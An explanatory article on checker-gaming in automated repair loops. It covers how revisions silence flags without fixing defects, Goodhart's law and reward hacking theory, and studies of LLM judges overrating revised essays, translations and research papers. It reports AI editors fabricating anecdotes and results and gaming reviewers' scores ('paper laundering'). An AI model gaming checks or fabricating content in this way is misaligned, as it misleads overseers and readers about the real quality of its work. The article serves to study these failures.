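# Checker-gaming in repair loops: when automated revision clears the checker's findings and leaves the defects

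## What a repair loop is, and how a checker's count can fall while the defects stay

A repair loop is an automated procedure in which one program produces a piece of work, a second program checks it, and the first revises the work in response to the checker's findings. The loop repeats until the checker finds nothing or the budget runs out. Software teams run repair loops on generated code, with a test suite or a static analyser (a tool that looks for faults in code without running it) as the checker. In repair loops for prose, the checker is usually a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the draft.

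A checker's count drops by one when a revision fixes a problem, but also when the revision leaves the problem in place and changes the wording around it enough that the checker no longer detects it. The natural way to judge a loop is to compare the checker's reports before and after, so a drop from eighty problems to eight looks like a tenfold improvement even if some of the missing problems are still in the text.

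### The loop, step by step

Call the inspecting program the *checker*, whether it is a language-model judge, a fact-checker, a static analyser or a test suite. Each finding it reports is a *flag*. A *defect* is a real fault in the work, flagged or not. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A model or a person generates a first version.
2. The checker goes over that version and outputs its flags, often with a score.
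3. The pipeline hands the flags, together with the current version, to a repairer, which is usually a language model.
4. The repairer writes a new version. This round of changes is one *repair pass*.
5. The checker goes over the new version.
6. The loop stops, or returns to step 3 with the new flags.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, compress all this into one line, for the case of an author who revises a research paper against an AI-written review. Without their symbols for the model and its prompt, it reads:

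s(i+1) = μ( s(i), f(s(i)) )

Here s(i) is the i-th version of the paper, f produces the review and μ makes the edit. The equation has no term for the paper's true quality. A fault missing from the review survives unless μ happens to fix it.

Repair loops differ in when they stop. Hatzel and colleagues run ten rounds per paper regardless of the result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs, grades them itself, and keeps refining each proof until it gives it a perfect score or reaches the limit on attempts. This kind of stopping rule relies much more on the checker, because a clean verdict ends the revision.

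### What can happen to a flag

In an invented example, a museum has a leaflet about a bridge, and a checker compares the names and dates in the leaflet with the town archive. The bridge opened in 1827, but the leaflet gives the year as 1872 because somebody swapped two digits. The checker flags the error.

If the repairer corrects the year to 1827, the pass has *removed* the defect. If it writes 1873, the next check flags the date again. If it writes that the bridge opened "in the early 1870s", the date is still false, but the flag goes away because this checker only looks up exact years. The pass has then *silenced* the defect.

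(The repairer could also drop the date altogether. Whether that counts as removal depends on what the leaflet is for. If visitors read it to learn when the bridge opened, the edit has traded a false statement for a missing one, and anyone counting defects has to decide beforehand how to score the trade.)

Checkers also flag correct statements, and such a flag is called a *false alarm*. Suppose the leaflet correctly states that the coast road runs over the bridge, but the checker matches the wrong archive entry and reports that the bridge carries the railway. If the repairer leaves the sentence alone, the flag will probably come back. If it rewords the sentence but keeps it correct, the flag might clear. If it follows the flag and puts the railway on the bridge, it creates a new error, called an *introduced* defect, and the checker reports nothing because the new sentence agrees with the wrong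 entry.

Other defects never enter the repair loop because the checker cannot report them. For example, a checker that compares names and dates cannot report that two paragraphs of the leaflet contradict each other about why the town wanted a bridge. Such a class of defects is called a *blind spot*. The loop leaves these defects in the blind spot and adds the silenced ones to it.

Finding out what a pass did requires an *independent measure*, a judgement of the same work that played no part in the loop. For example, a local historian could rate both versions without knowing which came first. Another option is a *held-out check*, such as a second list of archive facts, whose content and results the repairer can never access. *Checker-gaming* is lowering the number of flags, or raising the checker's score, through changes that do not remove defects. The term does not imply intent, so a repairer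 that blurs the date has gamed the checker whether it did so on purpose or because leaflets are often vague.

### One pass in numbers

In an invented example, a document has 100 defects, and a checker flags 60 of them and raises 20 false alarms, for a total of 80 flags. The checker's *precision* is the share of its flags that are real defects, here 60 of 80. Its *recall* is the share of real defects that it flags, here 60 of 100.

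The repairer now makes one pass. It removes 30 of the 60 flagged defects, hides 24 from the checker without fixing them, and leaves 6 flagged. It also clears 18 of the 20 false alarms. Fifteen of those rewrites do no harm, and 3 introduce new errors that the checker misses. Assume the second check raises no new flags.

| | Before the pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 80 | 8 |
| of which false alarms | 20 | 2 |
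| Defects | 100 | 73 |
| of which flagged | 60 | 6 |
| of which not flagged | 40 | 67 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 60% | about 8% |

Flags have fallen by 90% and defects by 27%. The 73 remaining defects are 40 that the checker never flagged, 24 that lost their flags without being fixed, 6 that are still flagged and 3 that the revisions introduced. Only 30 of the 72 flags that disappeared correspond to fixed defects.

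The checker's precision is the same before and after the repairs. An engineer who spot-checks the remaining flags will find that three in four are still real, and may well conclude that the checker is working properly. But its recall has fallen, and measuring recall requires knowing about defects that the checker did not report.

A fall in recall is not by itself evidence of gaming, because correct repairs can also lower it. Suppose the repairer had removed all 54 flagged defects that lost their flags and reworded all 18 false alarms harmlessly. The document would then have 46 defects, 6 of them flagged, and recall would still have dropped from 60% to 13%. This happens because repair removes the defects that the checker is good at finding, so a larger share of the remaining defects are ones it is bad at finding.

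*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) makes the same point about a related loop, in which a cheap model answers questions, a stronger model rejects some of the answers, and the cheap model then trains on corrections of the rejected ones. The paper defines the blind-spot rate as the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so recall is one minus that rate. Because the loop "removes verifier-detectable errors and retains verifier-undetectable ones", they derive that the error rate approaches a floor of roughly the initial error rate times the initial blind-spot rate. In the invented document, the corresponding floor is 100 × 0.4, or 40 defects. Rajput and colleagues report that they never observed the floor, because training made their small models worse. Revising a text is also different from retraining a model, but the selection argument doesn't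 depend on the training step. For a repair loop, 40 is if anything too low, because it assumes no silencing and no introduced defects.

### Goodhart's law and the proxy

The general problem is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of what reads as the economist Charles Goodhart's own account, describes how each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted.

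In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the version most people know in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes both.

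In a repair loop, the regularity is the relationship between the number of flags and the number of defects. The invented document had 0.8 flags per defect before the pass. Someone who trusted that ratio afterwards would infer from 8 flags that there were 10 defects, when there were actually 73.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the idea a formal shape. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. The designer has a true reward in mind but can only write down a *proxy*, a stand-in that the system actually optimises. They call the pair hackable if there exist two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher:

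J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, then improving the proxy can never make things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher on the proxy by cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things only if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it includes. This condition is very demanding for a checker, because all the defects it misses would together have to matter no more than one defect of a kind it reports. A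 checker that misses 40 defects in 100 would rarely meet it.

The theorems are harder to apply to repair loops. Skalse and colleagues prove that across the set of all randomised policies, a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is always hackable. Over any finite set of policies, however, some non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. A document has a finite, though astronomically large, number of possible versions, so the first, stronger result does not apply directly. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, because the optimisation still has to move to a policy that scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

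*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a baseline. The proxy correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what that policy achieved. If the unrevised draft is the baseline, the invented pass is not reward hacking, because it reduced the document's defects from 100 to 73. It still involved a lot of checker-gaming, since 24 flags disappeared by silencing. A pass can therefore improve a document while making the checker's count an unreliable measure of the defects that remain.

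*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus some discrepancy, to show when pursuing a higher score can make the work worse. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, only a weak form of the law holds, in which pushing the measure higher yields little but does no harm. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the strong form holds, and the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the very highest scores. This is because, when the checker scores a few drafts far too highly, a search for top scores ends up at those drafts.

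### Why a loop optimises without any training

Most of the literature on proxies concerns training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to raise a reward. A repair loop leaves the weights unchanged, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that revising a text against an evaluator's feedback still optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Skalse and colleagues define "optimising" as running a search process that yields a sequence of candidates and tends to move towards those with a higher proxy reward. This definition is broad enough to cover a repair loop, where the candidates are successive drafts.

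Because of the order of its steps, a repair loop selects for edits that clear flags. If the checker still flags a passage after an edit, the passage goes back to the repairer for another attempt. Otherwise, the edit stays and the passage drops off the list, even if the edit only hid the defect from the checker.

Another invented calculation shows what this does over several passes. It starts with 100 flagged defects, half of them easy to fix and half hard. In each pass, the repairer removes 60% of the easy defects that are still flagged but only 5% of the hard ones, and it accidentally silences 10% of each. The first pass removes about 32 defects and silences 10. But the easy defects quickly run out, and by the fourth pass the repairer removes only about 2 and silences about 3. From then on, the loop hides more defects than it fixes, even though the repairer hasn't changed. The flag count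 still falls in every pass, and a rule of "continue until clean" keeps sending the hard defects back to the repairer until each one is removed or silenced.

Results from repeated revision are at least consistent with this. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports that when verification was noisy, extra rounds often brought diminishing returns and sometimes made results worse.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, separate the moving parts more carefully. They treat the work as a plan that is either valid or invalid, and assign four rates to the loop: how often the verifier accepts an invalid plan (ρ₀), how often it rejects a valid one (ρ₁), how often repair turns an invalid plan into a valid one (α), and how often repair damages a valid one (β). If every round triggers a repair, the share Q of valid plans changes by

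Q(t+1) = Q(t)·(1 − β) + (1 − Q(t))·α

and tends towards α/(α + β). With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, that is two thirds. A batch of plans that starts out 80% valid would drop to 76% after one round of repair and carry on down from there.

The operator sees the acceptance rate, which in the same model equals ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)·Q. Wu and colleagues warn that acceptance can rise while validity falls, and name two causes: a verifier that barely discriminates between valid and invalid plans, and error rates that drift. Under their formula, drift seems to be nearly the whole cause. As long as the verifier does better than chance and its error rates stay constant, the expected acceptance rate rises and falls with validity. Poor discrimination only makes those changes in acceptance smaller. For expected acceptance to rise while validity falls, ρ₀ or ρ₁ has to change while the loop is running. Silencing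 raises ρ₀, since every faulty text that gets past the checker because of an edit is one more false acceptance. A checker may therefore perform considerably worse on drafts that have been through the loop than it did when someone measured its error rates on fresh drafts, even though the checker itself hasn't changed.

### Three routes to the same count

So far we have mostly considered a repairer that tries to fix the defects but sometimes fails. There are at least two other ways to end up with a low count and a faulty document.

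A checker's count can fall while the defects stay, even when the repairer is honestly trying to fix what the checker flags. Some edits move a defect into the checker's blind spot instead of fixing it, and the loop keeps those edits along with the good ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with an example from training. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If a proxy for quality has picked up on length, selecting answers by that proxy makes them longer without making them better. Pan and colleagues suspect that the effect is worse when the same model both writes and judges, because the writer and the judge then share shortcuts and misread the same passages in the same way.

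Overcompliance is a different mechanism, in which the repairer obeys a mistaken flag and changes text that was correct. It stems from poor precision in the checker, whereas blind spots stem from poor recall. Wu and colleagues describe a sequence in which the verifier rejects a valid plan, the repairer damages it, and the verifier accepts the damaged version. A stopping rule that demands zero flags makes this more likely, because it rules out leaving the text alone, the only response that is always safe against a false alarm. Overcompliance is also the mechanism that can leave the document plainly worse than it began, since each such edit adds a defect and removes none.

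In deliberate exploitation, a person or system works out what the checker rewards and supplies that instead of a repair. It can begin with the person who writes the instructions. Hatzel and colleagues compare a setting that permits only cosmetic edits with an adversarial one that encourages the editing model to get the paper accepted by any means, including fabricating results. Exploitation might also begin with the repairer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to actively manipulate their proxy, but it expected that later systems might well be able to.

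These routes overlap only partly with the usual taxonomy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. In the extremal case, optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. In the causal case, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, as with length and quality. The adversarial case is deliberate exploitation. Blind spots plus selection can involve any of the first three. Overcompliance doesn't fit neatly into the list, because the repairer is obeying a specific mistake by the checker, and a checker with no blind spots on the original draft could still cause it.

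The flag count cannot distinguish these routes from one another or from honest repair. In the earlier example, the count fell from 80 flags to 8. If the repairer fixed all 54 of the defects whose flags cleared and introduced no errors at the 18 false alarms, the document now has 46 defects. If it cleared the 54 flags without fixing the defects and turned each of the 18 false alarms into a new error, the document has 118 defects, more than at the start. The checker reports 8 flags in both cases and in every case between. The repairer's intention is even harder to determine, because an edit that replaces 1872 with "the early 1870s" is identical whether the repairer made it out of habit or to get past the checker.

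A falling count can also reflect real repairs. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of loops that edit the code behind technical drawings, concludes that refinement stays effective under an unreliable verifier, as long as the verifier does not accept too early and gives feedback the repairer can act on. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that proofs improved substantially with more rounds of refinement, although that claim rests on verification scores. A loop whose count fell from 80 to 8 might really have reduced the document's defects to 46, but confirming this requires looking for defects by some means other than the checker.

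## College essays rewritten for a language-model judge

A college application essay has no answer key, so a checker's score is only an opinion. Pan and colleagues built a repair loop in which a language model judged such essays, and they paid people to rate the versions the loop produced. These independent ratings can be compared with the judge's scores in each round.

### One model as author and judge

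The essays came from a public collection of personal application essays from 2019, early enough that the applicants probably wrote them without a language model. After filtering, 23 remained. Pan and colleagues ran the loop once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, two now-outdated OpenAI models from 2023. In each run, the same model was both judge and author, with different instructions for each role. Five rounds of editing gave six versions of each essay, including the original.

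The judge, the author and the human raters all worked from one rubric with four items, each scored from 1 to 10:

- Style: the writer's voice, awareness of an audience, and organisation.
- Depth: how well the essay reflects on the experience it describes.
- Details: vivid description and development.
- Conventions: grammar, punctuation and editing.

The judge and the raters also gave an overall score. They used the same rubric, so a difference between their scores can't come from different official criteria.

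The instructions required the judge to suggest improvements in every round, even to a good essay, and required the author to make real edits instead of copying the text. The loop could therefore never run out of flags, and it stopped only at the five-round limit. Neither the judge nor the author was told that the other was a language model, and the judge's instructions presented the essay as a college student's work.

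Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation the author and the judge could see. Each role saw either one or three previous rounds, which makes four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, every model produced 92 trajectories.

The 23 human raters were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, and they had to pass a trial round on essays of known quality. Three of them scored each essay. No rater saw two versions from the same trajectory, so nobody could reward an essay for improving on its previous draft. The same model served as both the in-loop judge, which saw the conversation history, and a fresh judge, which scored each essay without that history and had no influence on later edits.

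### What the scores did

Pan and colleagues plot the average scores as curves without giving the values. With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the humans scored the original essays about the same. The in-loop judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and levelled off at the top, while the human scores stagnated, then fell in the last round. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

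With GPT-4, the in-loop judge and the human scorers diverged less. The judge still scored too high, most visibly in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end, so the two sets of scores didn't move in opposite directions. Stronger models may be less susceptible, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

Conventions was the only rubric item on which both GPT-3.5's in-loop judge and the human judges saw continued improvement. On the other three, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell. A plausible reason is that grammar is the closest thing in the rubric to a rule that a checker can apply, whereas a judge has much more room for error in deciding whether reflection is "thoughtful and convincing".

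The only exact scores are the judge's own, in two sample trajectories. In both, the author and the judge saw three previous rounds.

| Judge and item | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 | Edit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
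| GPT-4, Style | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4, Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4, Details | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4, Conventions | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The GPT-3.5 essay is about a student whose choral speaking team fails to turn up for practice. The first edit is mostly paraphrase. It replaces the student's image, "I felt a shadow enveloping me", with the name of a feeling, "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". The score for Details, the item for vivid description, still rose from 5 to 8.

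The feedback on the third edit included a request for specifics about how the student won the team's trust. The fourth edit instead added general sentences about empathetic leadership and cut the closing joke, which revealed that the team made the top three. The next feedback omitted the request, and the Details score rose by a point. After the fifth edit, which made similar changes, the request returned and the Details score went back down. The fourth edit had cleared the finding for one round without fixing the defect, possibly by luck, given how noisy this judge was.

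The GPT-4 essay began as generic advice about thinking happy thoughts, and the judge's feedback repeatedly called for personal anecdotes. The author added a lonely semester at college, and then a best friend called Lisa, a lawyer who has "learned to dance in the rain". Neither is in the original. The depth score rose from 7 to 9 and then to 10. In a real application these anecdotes would be fabrications, and the human raters had no way to catch them, because they saw one version at a time and the rubric did not cover whether the stories were true. Some of the late rise in human scores for GPT-4 may therefore reflect invented material.

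### Did the essay mislead the judge, or did the history?

Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts that the author and judge share. They say these shortcuts steer the edits towards a "shared adversarial example", an essay that fools both.

The fresh judge's scores are evidence against this explanation. The fresh judge is the same model with the same weaknesses, so if the final essays were adversarial examples for GPT-3.5, it should have overrated them too. Instead, its scores stayed close to the human scores. Most of the inflation probably came from the earlier material in the in-loop judge's context, before the latest draft. The fall in human scores, however, does come from the text, since the raters saw nothing else.

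Another result, though, fits Pan and colleagues' view that the gap depends on shared context. The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, whether one or three, and was larger at three. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. If history simply inflated the judge's scores, it should have done so whenever the judge saw three rounds, however many the author saw. But a significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another do not establish that the settings differ, and each setting had only 23 essays.

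The two findings are compatible if the essay misleads only a judge that has read the conversation. For example, the author might make the change the judge last requested, and the judge might give credit for it because the request is still in its context. The GPT-4 feedback reads a bit like this. It praises "the addition of a personal anecdote" and, a round later, "the addition of a second personal story", but a reader who saw only the latest draft could not have known that either had been added. Part of the original explanation would then hold, but the adversarial example would be the essay together with its history, and a college admissions officer would see only the essay.

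In the GPT-3.5 sample, the author appears to have returned the second edit unchanged as the third, against its instructions. Although the text was the same, its score fell from 9 to 7 on Details and from 9 to 8 on Depth. So a longer history does not raise every score, and a two-point difference in one trajectory may be just noise.

Separating the two explanations requires holding the text fixed and changing only the history. One could take the finished trajectories and have the judge score each original essay and each final version several times:

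1. alone;
2. after the real sequence of drafts and feedback;
3. with only a note that the essay is a revision;
4. after the same drafts in reverse order, so that the original appears to be the newest version.

If seeing the revision history inflates the judge's scores, the original essay should score higher in the reversed sequence than it does alone. If the text itself causes the inflation, the final version should beat the original by too much even when the judge sees no history. Repeating the test with a judge from another developer would show whether the error is specific to the author's own model. Having some human raters read the drafts in order would also help, because people may inflate scores too when they watch an essay being revised.

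*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) comes close to this design. Its judge scores an answer from 0 to 5 in three conditions: with no information about earlier rounds, with a note that the answer is a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and a previous judge's score. The total effect then splits into two parts,

Δ(C2 − C0) = Δ(C1 − C0) + Δ(C2 − C1)

where C0, C1 and C2 are the three conditions in order. The first part is the effect of calling something a revision, and the second is the effect of adding the attempt number and the old score. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the independence of later ones. That supports the general suspicion about history, but it doesn't settle the essay case. A judge that merely stuck to its earlier scores would hold an essay near its low starting mark, so GPT-3.5's rising scores need something more, such as an expectation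 that revisions are better.

In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes market reports and revises them against a reviewer's scores, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role. The reviewer sees its earlier reviews and the writer's replies, and the researchers worried that it might raise its scores because it expected later drafts to be better. Over 20 reports, the first scores averaged around 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and every report reached a perfect 10 on both within four rounds. To rule out expectation as the only cause, they had the same model compare versions in pairs without telling it which came later. It consistently preferred the later ones, so the text had changed in some way that the model favoured even without seeing the history. It is less clear whether human readers would agree, because the two human reviewers scored only the final reports,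 and the comparison between rounds rests on the researchers' own brief inspection.

### Inflation without a history

Judges that haven't seen earlier drafts can also overrate revised text, particularly when their scores decide which revisions survive. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ran six models for ten rounds on translation, sentence writing and mathematics. Each model judged its own work and saw only the latest version. The paper defines self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the true score.

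One graduate student rated translations from Yoruba into English on a scale from −25 (worst possible) to 0 (perfect). For each model, the student rated 50 outputs from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth.

| Model | Human score, start | Human score, round 10 | Own score, start | Own score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
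| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

All three models eventually scored their own translations as nearly flawless, while the human scores barely moved or got worse. In one example, the source is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes "that have developed diabetes", and GPT-4 and the human rater both scored it −11. After two refinements, the translation described the rats as "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes. The human rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

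Part of this inflation is automatic. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before, so the score of the surviving text could only go up. Suppose a judge's scores are the true quality plus independent, normally distributed errors, and ten revisions are all exactly as good as the original. The highest of the eleven scores exceeds the true quality by about 1.6 standard deviations of the error on average, even though the judge favours none of the versions. A further test by Xu and colleagues fits this account. Without any revision, they drew several translations from LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, and had it select the best. Its self-bias was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose among 32.

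Selection is only part of the explanation, however. Xu and colleagues also took 100 translations from a different system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase them in their own style, without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but the models scored the paraphrases as improvements. This is much better evidence of a shared misjudgement of the text than the essay experiment. The difference may come from the task, since a model that misreads a Yoruba sentence will misread it both when translating and when judging. It may also come from the loop, because Pan and colleagues kept every edit, whatever its score.

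### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Several newer studies test parts of the mechanism, and they support the influence of context more strongly than a model's general preference for its own writing.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, so prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then scored all the selections blind on a 7-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but some of those models had also made better selections. After controls for quality and each judge's strictness, and without two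 judges that hardly discriminated between selections, the models' preference for their own selections was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores. Neither test involved revision. The judge in the essay loop saw no such label, so this bias probably can't explain the GPT-3.5 result, but it could add to score inflation in any loop where a model is told it is grading its own work.

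Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A second review in the same session, with the first still visible, had 21% precision and 23% recall, while a review in a fresh session had 32% and 27%. This supports separate contexts as a design rule, but less strongly than Song first claimed. A corrected version of the paper no longer finds that the fresh-session review was significantly better than a single review in the original session, and the fresh and repeated reviews were in different languages.

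The instruction to keep editing may be a simpler explanation for the fall in human scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that pressure to revise does the most damage when there is no evidence to go back to. It ran repair loops in which a program, not a language model, scored the results. On questions whose answers depend on a source text, feedback from a judge that couldn't see the source left the work 0.037 below its starting score, and a control condition lost nearly as much, 0.030. The essay author was under similar pressure and had no evidence about the student's life beyond the essay itself.

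Newer judges can still overrate a text with no history if an optimisation process searches hard enough for their weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised scores by starting every answer with a preamble that used the judge's preferred terms but had no substance. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar weakness by training a model against a judge that had no reference answers. The judge accepted 72% of incorrect answers, but only about 1% when it had to give its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. This remedy does not work for application essays, because they have no correct answer.

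## Research papers revised to satisfy an AI reviewer

An editing model can improve a paper's description of an experiment but can't rerun the experiment, so it can't fix many of the faults that reviewers find. If the reviewer's score rises after editing anyway, it matters whether the score would also have risen without any editing.

### Ten rounds with editing and ten without

Hatzel and colleagues took 984 submissions to the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), about two thirds accepted and one third rejected, and put each through ten rounds of review and editing. One open model, Qwen-3.6-35B, reviewed and edited the papers, giving each version an overall score from 1 to 5.

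They tested a *constrained* instruction that allowed only cosmetic changes, an *adversarial* one that allowed any change, and a *default* one that neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. As a baseline, Qwen also scored the unedited papers ten more times. The table compares the first score with the last.

| Setting | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
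| Unedited, scored again | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% | −0.03 |
| Default | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% | 0.10 |
| Constrained | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% | 0.20 |

The effect size d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and a d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Hatzel and colleagues required p < 0.001 for significance. Across the whole set of papers, only the constrained setting met that threshold.

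After cosmetic editing, scores rose for 354 papers (more than one in three) and fell for 220, but with no editing they still rose for 267 (27%) and fell for 277. Editing is therefore associated with about 87 more rises and 57 fewer falls, which is a real effect but much smaller than 354 papers. The abstract's description of a "statistically significant increase of overall scores for up to 35% of papers" is misleading, because the test concerns the average change over all papers and cannot establish that any single rise is significant.

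(Nor does the subtraction mean that editing helped exactly 87 papers. The edits might have lifted a few papers a lot, or nudged most of them by less than the scale can register. The percentages are compatible with both.)

The baseline matters so much because Qwen is a very inconsistent reviewer. When it reviewed each paper three times with the same instructions, at least one score differed from the others for 52% to 85% of papers, depending on the instructions. For two other open models, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.3, the figure never exceeded 36%.

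An author who used such a loop on a real submission would see an even higher score, because he could keep whichever version scored best. As in the translation loop that kept only higher-scoring revisions, picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the work is no better. Hatzel and colleagues avoid this bias by comparing the first round with the last, regardless of the scores in between. Any study that reports each paper's best round needs a baseline that also takes the best of the same number of scores.

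A higher score from this reviewer may also be only weak evidence that a paper has improved. Hatzel and colleagues compared the models' scores with the closest human review of the same paper, which favors the models, but Qwen's correlation was still only about 0.2. Agreement between human reviewers of the same paper was also low, at 0.31. The content of the reviews perhaps matters more for a repair loop. GPT-5.4-mini, which did best on this measure, mentioned only about 41% to 44% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed, according to a language model that matched the two lists. If that is roughly right, more than half of the human reviewers' objections never reach the editor.

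### Permission to fabricate

The adversarial instruction had half the overall effect of cosmetic editing, even though it let the model invent results and cosmetic editing only let it polish sentences. It asked the model to describe baselines that nobody ran, improve the numbers in the tables, and make up a proof where the reviewer found a claim unsupported. On papers that human reviewers had rejected, the adversarial instruction had an effect of d = 0.24, compared with 0.32 for cosmetic editing. On accepted papers, the effects were 0.03 and 0.13, respectively.

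The comparison is less precise than it looks because about a third of the papers seem to be missing from the adversarial setting. The percentages for that setting are consistent with a total of 660 papers but not with 984.

Hatzel and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is that invented methods contradict other parts of the paper and the next review penalises the contradiction. This seems plausible to methodologists and would mean that the checker catches some of the defects the repairer introduces. It also fits the larger share of scores that moved in either direction.

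Their second explanation is that safety training held the model back from serious fabrication. Their evidence is that the editor almost always labelled its edits "Methodological-Augmentation" when more aggressive labels such as "Hallucinated-Evidence" were available. But they define Methodological-Augmentation as adding new experiments, baselines or ablations "even if they were not performed". (An ablation removes one component of a system to see how much it contributes.) Choosing this label repeatedly doesn't suggest much restraint. The model may still have written harmless edits under it, but only the edited text could show that.

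It is also unclear whether the cosmetic edits improved the papers. The constrained editor mostly clarified existing points and reorganised text, which can improve a paper. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have human reviewers score the edited versions or try a different model as the reviewer.

### One rewrite by a stronger model

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a clearer effect with far less effort. They randomly selected 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A model received the full source of each paper and an AI review, then rewrote the whole paper once, for about 25 cents. Baumann and colleagues call this *paper laundering*. They used four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two plus Claude Sonnet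 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations.

Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, a significant increase in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with all three reviewers. The GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more than Claude's. Because both rewriters were GPT models, this fits a preference among reviewers for text from their own model family.

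Baumann and colleagues report no re-scoring of unedited papers. This is a smaller problem for the average score than for the share of papers whose scores rose. They chose the papers at random, so noise should raise about as many scores as it lowers and can't easily produce a consistent rise in the average. But noise alone would raise some papers' scores, so the share that rose needs a baseline. The 24 combinations also reuse the same 60 papers, so they are not 24 independent confirmations.

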